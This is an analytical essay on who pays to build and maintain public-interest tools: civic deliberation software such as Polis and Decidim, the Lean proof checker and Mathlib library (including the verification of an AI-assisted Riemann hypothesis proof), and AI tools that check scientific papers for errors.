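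Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years. In September 2026 it announced a $10 million call for community-led projects (Humanity AI, 2026). Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years (Humanity AI, *Open Call for Proposals*, 2026). One suggested project is an assembly of educators to set rules for AI in schools. Applications closed on 21 October, so it is too early for results.

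The largest grant under Humanity AI's call, spread over three years, would come to $333,000 a year, nearly as much as the Polis nonprofit spent in 2022. But maintaining a general-purpose tool does not obviously fit the call, which covers education, work and culture and excludes projects that mainly promote the adoption of particular AI tools. Humanity AI has good reason not to pay for AI companies' marketing, but this exclusion also makes it harder to fund a free deliberation tool that already works and needs more users.

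In *AI and Democracy*, based on interviews with 40 funders, researchers and other specialists for the Packard Foundation, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) report that some people in the field have asked funders of civic technology to support "getting to scale" as well as early ideas. Packard is also one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI.

The European Union funds research projects that include trials with the public. The European Research Executive Agency's *Is the future of democracy digital?* (2026) features one called PERYCLES. Another, IDEAL, has built a multilingual discussion platform and a mobile app, both online in November. A research consortium normally breaks up when its grant ends, so the platform's survival will depend on whether a city or an EU institution pays to run it.

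Barcelona has shown that a public body can fund tools for deliberation. Its city council started Decidim, an open-source platform for proposals, debates and participatory budgets, in 2016 and has paid for much of its development since. Many other governments now use the software. Unlike a research funder, Barcelona needed the platform for its own consultations, so it had a reason to keep paying for it.

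### Who builds the tools

Since few funders pay for upkeep, many builders look for customers elsewhere. The source of their income influences what they build.

| Builder | Example | Main source of money | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nonprofit | The Computational Democracy Project | Donations and consulting | Few staff and little money for upkeep |
| Company laboratory | Jigsaw | Its parent company | The parent may lose interest |
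| Venture-backed firm | Remesh | Investors and business clients | Business clients' needs come first |
| Polling company | YouGov | Business and government clients | Slow to try new methods |
| Government team | Britain's i.AI | Taxes | Builds for its own government first |

Remesh, whose software lets large groups answer questions and react to one another's answers, has raised more than $40 million from investors, about 100 times the Polis nonprofit's revenue in 2022. One $10 million round was aimed explicitly at the market research industry, where companies pay to learn what customers think. Remesh can afford more engineers than Polis, and public bodies can use its product too. But if a retailer and a town council want different features, Remesh will usually build what the retailer wants.

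The legal form of the organization behind a tool can affect whether governments adopt it. Some German civic-technology groups have set themselves up as businesses because officials regard commercial suppliers as more reliable than nonprofits. Public tenders may also require insurance, security certificates and several years of accounts. A large polling company already has these, but there may be no one to do the paperwork for a free tool.

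### Governments as buyers

Governments are the natural customers, and many have tried AI in consultations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries. In Finland, the public innovation fund Sitra used Polis in 2024 to consult more than 18,000 people. But most government use is still occasional or limited to pilots, according to UkrINTEI's Ukrainian summary of the report. One year's innovation budget can cover a pilot, but a permanent service needs funding every year.

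Officials are most willing to buy tools that save them work. The most common uses of AI that the OECD found include chatbots, translation and software for making sense of large numbers of comments. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) reports that a tool in Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation. Britain's i.AI built its own tool, Consult, which the government estimated in 2025 could save officials 75,000 days of work a year.

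Officials can ignore a summary of comments more easily than a statement that 1,000 residents have drafted, criticised and approved. This may make the Habermas Machine less attractive to the bodies best able to pay for it. The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government?* (2026) notes that the EU has plenty of consultation portals but often no guarantee that the responses will affect a decision. A government that mainly wants to look attentive gets most of the benefit from announcing a consultation.

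France had this problem with a process that used no AI. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. In Taiwan, a process called vTaiwan used Polis in 2015 to find common ground on regulating Uber, and the government adopted rules that reflected much of it. By the organisers' count, more than 80% of the 26 issues that vTaiwan had handled by 2018 led to decisive government action. But the government had no duty to act, and vTaiwan became less influential in later years.

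There are good reasons to keep such exercises advisory. Unlike a council, 18,000 visitors to a website cannot be voted out, and a well-organised group could flood an online consultation. If elected officials had to reply in public and give reasons for rejecting each proposal, they would still make the decision but would find the exercise harder to ignore. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, accepts public contracts only from partners who commit in advance to high standards. A foundation could similarly refuse to fund a city's tool until the council promised in writing to answer what residents said.

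### What cheaper software changes

AI has made software much cheaper to write. In 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of new code. The work took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI use, excluding salaries, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, November 2026). One engineer did most of it with a team's support, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. But GitHub had an old program to check the new one against, while the builders of a mediation tool would first have to find out what mediators and residents need.

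Even so, cheaper code makes it easier to share the cost of a tool. If the hundred cities' tool cost $2 million to build, 34 cities would have to split the cost to gain more than they paid. At $200,000, four cities would be enough, and their planning departments might be able to arrange that with a few phone calls.

Running the models need not cost much either. Tessler and colleagues suggest handling 1,000 residents as 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally across the whole assembly, for a total of 111 mediations. Each might use 400,000 tokens, counting the drafts, the predicted reactions and one round of revision. At $0.50 per million tokens, all 111 would cost about $22.

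Involving residents would cost far more than adapting the software. Suppose the city mails 20,000 invitations at $1 each to recruit 1,000 people, pays each of them $20, and spends $30,000 on staff to run the event and help people who struggle with computers. That comes to $70,000. If adapting the software used to cost $10,000 and now costs $1,000, the total falls from $80,000 to $71,000, or about 11%.

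Face-to-face assemblies cost even more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes them as slow, expensive and limited to a few dozen people at a time. France's climate convention was larger, with 150 members, and cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 a member. An online tool can avoid travel and hotel costs, but a city that wants a representative sample of residents still has to recruit people who don't answer the first letter.

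A city may have to spend more on checking who is taking part, because the AI systems that write code cheaply can also write thousands of plausible comments from residents who do not exist. It also has to show people that the software has summarised their comments fairly. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and challenge it. A council that bought the software to save staff time may not want to hire people to answer those challenges.

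Cheaper software could also hurt the organisations that maintain these tools. An agency that once paid the Computational Democracy Project for an accessibility feature may soon ask an AI agent to write it instead. Polis's licence requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the new code, so other cities could use the feature too. But the nonprofit would lose a fee that helped pay its staff, who would still have to check the code, add it to the main version and help when a consultation breaks down.

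## Tools for checking mathematics and science

A computer can check a mathematical proof completely. Mathematicians and programmers have built a free system for doing this, called Lean, and AI companies now depend on it. Empirical science has no equivalent, because no program can verify that a laboratory took the measurements it reported. Software can still catch many errors in scientific papers, but the people best placed to pay for it often have reasons not to.

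### How a computer checks a proof

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. To formalise this proof, the mathematician writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean. The step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) must use a rule of arithmetic that Lean has already accepted. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

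Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, while he worked at Microsoft. Its kernel has only about 8,000 lines of code (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*), so experts can inspect it closely. Other people have written kernels in different programming languages. A false proof that exploited a bug in one kernel would probably fail in the others.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would take one line, since any even number n is 1 + (n − 1), and Lean would accept it. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus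 18 equals 35.

### Mathlib and its reviewers

Nearly every proof builds on earlier ones. Volunteers started Mathlib, a free library of mathematics written in Lean, in 2017. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counts 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors. Mathlib is close to a pure public good, because anyone can download it and use it without an expensive computer. In 2025, Lean's developers halved the memory needed to open the whole library, to three gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has.

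Reviewers' time is scarce. Before a theorem enters Mathlib, a person has to judge whether its definitions are general enough and fit with the rest of the library, because the proof-checking kernel cannot. Rothgang counts 53 reviewers, of whom only 26 can accept new material. The Mathlib Initiative, a paid team that supports the volunteers, reports that about 300 contributions were waiting in late 2025, typically for around two weeks.

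AI makes contributions much easier to write, and Mathlib's review queue has been growing. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a proposal to send AI-written proofs to a separate library. Lean's developers have since started one, Tau Ceti. Mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge them against published standards. This spares Mathlib's reviewers the extra work, though someone will still have to decide which parts of Tau Ceti belong in Mathlib.

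Universities employ many of Mathlib's volunteers, but they hire and promote mathematicians mainly for proving new theorems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments also give credit for maintaining shared projects. This would cost a university very little, but a department that made the change before its rivals might worry about its reputation, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

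### Who pays for Lean

Lean's first funding came from Microsoft, which employed de Moura when he wrote it. He now works for Amazon. In 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO, a focused research organisation, to turn Lean from a research project into dependable software. The Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) describes an early grant for this effort and says that the usual academic incentives are not well suited to such work.

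| Donor | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson | 2021 | $20 million | A Lean centre at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1.97 million | Lean FRO |
| Simons Foundation International | Around 2023 | $5 million | Lean FRO |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $10 million | Half to the Lean FRO, half to Mathlib |
| Harmonic, an AI company | February 2026 | $300,000 | Lean FRO |
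| Amazon | July 2026 | Not published | Lean FRO |
| XTX Markets | September 2026 | Not published | Lean FRO |
| AI for Math Fund | 2025 and 2026 | $31.5 million | Research grants, many of them involving Lean |

The Lean FRO's gifts with published amounts total about $12.3 million, or about $2.5 million a year over its five-year term. Amazon's gift is the largest in the Lean FRO's history, so it was presumably more than $5 million. This funding has given the public a steady supply of working software, including 12 versions of Lean in 2025. More than 50 university courses have used the language.

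Alex Gerko, who founded XTX Markets, which pays for the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, split $10M between the Lean FRO and Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* explains that the FRO's half pays for five engineers over three years and is meant to make Lean easier to use, partly by letting people work in more natural language. Mathlib's half set up the Mathlib Initiative, which planned to hire research mathematicians as reviewers and answer 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026. The initiative also promised quarterly reports on review times, so donors should be able to see whether their money sped up reviews.

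Renaissance Philanthropy also runs the AI for Math Fund, with XTX as its founding donor. The University of Cambridge reports that the first round awarded $18 million to 29 of 280 submissions. The average grant was therefore about $620,000. In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, mostly for grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting one or two years. The fund looks for work that is "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario". This is a test of additionality, but applicants know to describe their projects that way.

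Fourteen of the first 29 projects involve Lean. One of the larger awards went to a project worth about $1 million on AI assistants for Isabelle, an older proof system (University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*). MIT News reports that David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at MIT are connecting a large number theory database to Mathlib. These grants should produce useful tools and datasets, but most will run out before anyone knows who will maintain the results.

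The American government has also funded the field. In 2025 DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, announced a programme called expMath to build an AI "co-author" that could break hard problems into smaller results and prove them. The total budget is not clear from public documents. AI companies have since used their own money to achieve much of what the programme was aiming for, so it may add little unless it concentrates on things they neglect.

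Most of the money in the table with a published amount comes from Gerko and XTX. This is generous, but it leaves the field vulnerable if one donor changes their mind. XTX Markets lists a news story about the firm "striking gold with Anthropic", so some of its wealth comes from the industry that uses Lean.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, about nine times the length of Mathlib a year earlier.

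The next day, volunteers and Lean's developers certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The first was whether the statement was right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined, so nobody had to trust Anthropic's version. Dozens of people then compiled the proof on their own machines without errors. Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly. Finally, several kernels checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

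Sutherland, whose AI for Math grant links number theory to Mathlib, ran many of the checks at MIT, using Anthropic's Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled. The kernels' results do not depend on who runs them, and other people got the same results, which addresses the concern that Anthropic was checking its own work.

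Without Lean, mathematicians would have had to read the proof. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 85,000 hours, or 53 years of full-time work. Alpöge and Claude would no doubt have written something shorter for human readers, and a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. Reading that version at the same speed would still take about 380 hours, and experts have often needed years to agree on a difficult proof.

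Donations and volunteer work had produced much of what made the quick answer possible, some of it only months earlier. According to Lean FRO's timeline, Comparator, one of the two matching tools, launched in June 2026. In September, the FRO released con-leche, which is the other matching tool and also one of the kernels with a correctness proof. Anthropic could have built its own checker, but then it would have had to persuade outsiders to trust that checker.

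Other companies rely on the same infrastructure. In September, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written out the results in Lean.

### Whether AI companies pay for the upkeep

Amazon uses Lean, a proof checker, to verify the rules that limit what customers' AI agents may do. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon executives say they want Lean to stay outside the company because people trust a proof more when they can evaluate the tools behind it. By that reasoning, Amazon's own product is worth more if Lean is a public good. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the backbone of the company's mission, but the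 donation would hardly pay for one senior engineer for a year, including overheads.

The Lean FRO's timeline for 2026 repeatedly lists results from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no gifts from either. They may have contributed in ways the timeline leaves out, such as computing or bug reports, and the FRO says it is working with AI research teams to make the kernel more secure. Anthropic has supported other open-source software, for example by donating $1.5 million in April to the Apache Software Foundation (2026).

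Both companies have also promised to help mathematicians cope with AI-written mathematics, through a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026) announced in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the total as "funding and resources", so it may not all be cash. OpenAI pledged its share after a backlash from mathematicians, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts at the time. If the whole $15 million went to reviewing those, it would come to about $21,000 each, enough for careful reading, though that is a different job from maintaining Mathlib.

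Free-riding is a weak excuse for not paying for Lean. The gifts to the Lean FRO with published amounts would cover less than three hours of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A company that benefits even slightly from Lean could pay for all of it and still gain more than it spent. More likely, nobody at these companies has had to decide whether to pay, because the software has kept arriving.

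Company money would also damage Lean's independence less than it might damage that of a safety evaluator such as Redwood Research, because a mathematician who distrusts a kernel that Anthropic paid for can use another one. The greater danger is that donors would steer the developers' time towards the needs of AI agents and away from those of students and mathematicians. The Lean FRO's latest roadmap already gives agents a good deal of attention.

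The Lean FRO's five-year term ends in 2028, when it plans to become a permanent foundation like those behind Linux and the Rust programming language. Those foundations collect membership fees from companies that use the software, and a Lean foundation could do the same. Ten companies paying $500,000 each would provide $5 million a year, twice what the FRO's published gifts have provided annually.

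### Looking for errors in scientific papers

A program can check parts of an empirical paper. It can recalculate percentages and look for duplicated images. It can also rerun the paper's code on the original data to see whether the same numbers come out, which scientists usually call reproduction. To find out whether the result is true, somebody normally has to repeat the study with new data, which is called replication.

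YesNoError looks for mistakes in research papers by giving them to a language model. A cryptocurrency finances it, and its founders planned to let holders influence which papers it checked first. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* in March 2025 that it had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months. Nick Brown, a researcher who specialises in finding errors, looked at 40 papers it had flagged and found 14 false alarms. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that started around the same time, estimated its own false-alarm rate at around 10%. It spent between 15 cents and a few dollars on each paper.

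Models have improved greatly since then. In *To Err Is Human*, published in late 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to check papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 suspected mistakes (83%), most of them minor.

False alarms matter because checking them costs far more than running the AI. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a tool catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 40 flawed papers and 95 sound ones. If the AI costs $1 a paper and an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to check each flag, the computing costs $1,000 and the experts cost $27,000. A better model that wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound papers would cut the experts' bill to about $10,000, which someone would still have to pay.

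The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers led by the economist Abel Brodeur, relies on grants, and Coefficient Giving has been one of its funders. To test whether AI could reproduce published results, the institute randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with as little guidance as possible.

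The teams without AI had a success rate 57 percentage points higher than the AI-led teams and about the same as the AI-assisted teams. They also found more major errors than either group. The experiment was careful, but it used chatbots from 2024. Current agents can work on code for hours without help and would surely do much better. The test needs repeating every year or so, and few funders cover that kind of upkeep.

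### Who should pay for the checks

Finding an error mostly benefits people who never learn about it, such as a doctoral student who doesn't waste a year building on a false result. That student cannot pay to have every paper that might matter checked.

Authors could pay for checks, but a check could embarrass them, and they decide when to stop looking for errors. Many would welcome a private check before they submit a paper, but far fewer want a public one afterwards. A university that investigates one of its own professors may face legal costs, bad publicity and the loss of a grant, while most of the benefit goes to scientists elsewhere.

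Journals can also lose money by checking papers. Suppose a journal charges authors $3,000 for each paper it publishes. If a $20 check leads it to reject one more paper in 20, it loses an average of $150 in fees for each paper it checks, on top of the $20. Checking may improve its reputation, but this is uncertain because readers can't easily see which journals check well. Some journals check papers anyway. For example, the American Economic Association employs a data editor whose team tries to reproduce results before its journals publish them. The association's members read and write for its journals, so they get more of the benefit than a commercial publisher would.

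Paying people to check papers is possible but slow. The University of Bern gave a project called ERROR 250,000 Swiss francs to pay experts who find mistakes in published papers. It aimed to cover about 100 papers over four years, or about 2,500 francs each. ERROR also asks for the authors' consent, so those with the most to hide can refuse.

Human checkers are getting more to read. arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers before journals review them. Its moderators, mostly volunteers, check only that a submission is a proper piece of research on a suitable subject. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

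The number rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*. If a moderator spends five minutes on each paper, that is about 3,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of 26 people. A cap takes little work to enforce because nobody has to judge quality, but it also therefore blocks a productive researcher's third good paper and allows two bad ones from anybody else. A laboratory with ten members can still submit 20 papers.

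### Why mathematics attracts more company money

Companies have a private reason to care about checkable results. They can train a model by letting it attempt millions of proofs and rewarding it for those the kernel accepts. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, an early system that used Lean, this way. A kernel can check each proof at almost no cost, while a company that wanted to reward a model for correct claims about psychology would have to run a new experiment for each claim.

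Investors and prize sponsors also benefit when computers can check work cheaply. Pramaana Labs, a startup that uses Lean to verify software, raised $27 million in 2026, more than twice the total of all gifts to the Lean FRO whose amounts have been published. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize could hold a contest with thousands of entries partly because a computer could mark the answers. Nobody could run a replication contest on that scale, because judges would need to know the true result of each study in advance.

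Replication therefore still depends on grants and is expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which had about $2 million from Laura and John Arnold's foundation, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. By 2021 it had finished 50, at about $40,000 each. None of the original papers described its experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them without asking the authors, and some authors did not help. AI might have designed the new experiments faster, but it could not have supplied missing cells or data.

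Funders can make some empirical work cheaper to check by requiring grantees to publish their data and code. If an AI agent could then rerun a paper's analysis for $50, including some human review, $1 million would cover 20,000 papers. The same money would pay to repeat 25 cancer experiments. A sensible funder would probably rerun analyses first and save the experiments for findings that doctors or drug companies were about to rely on.
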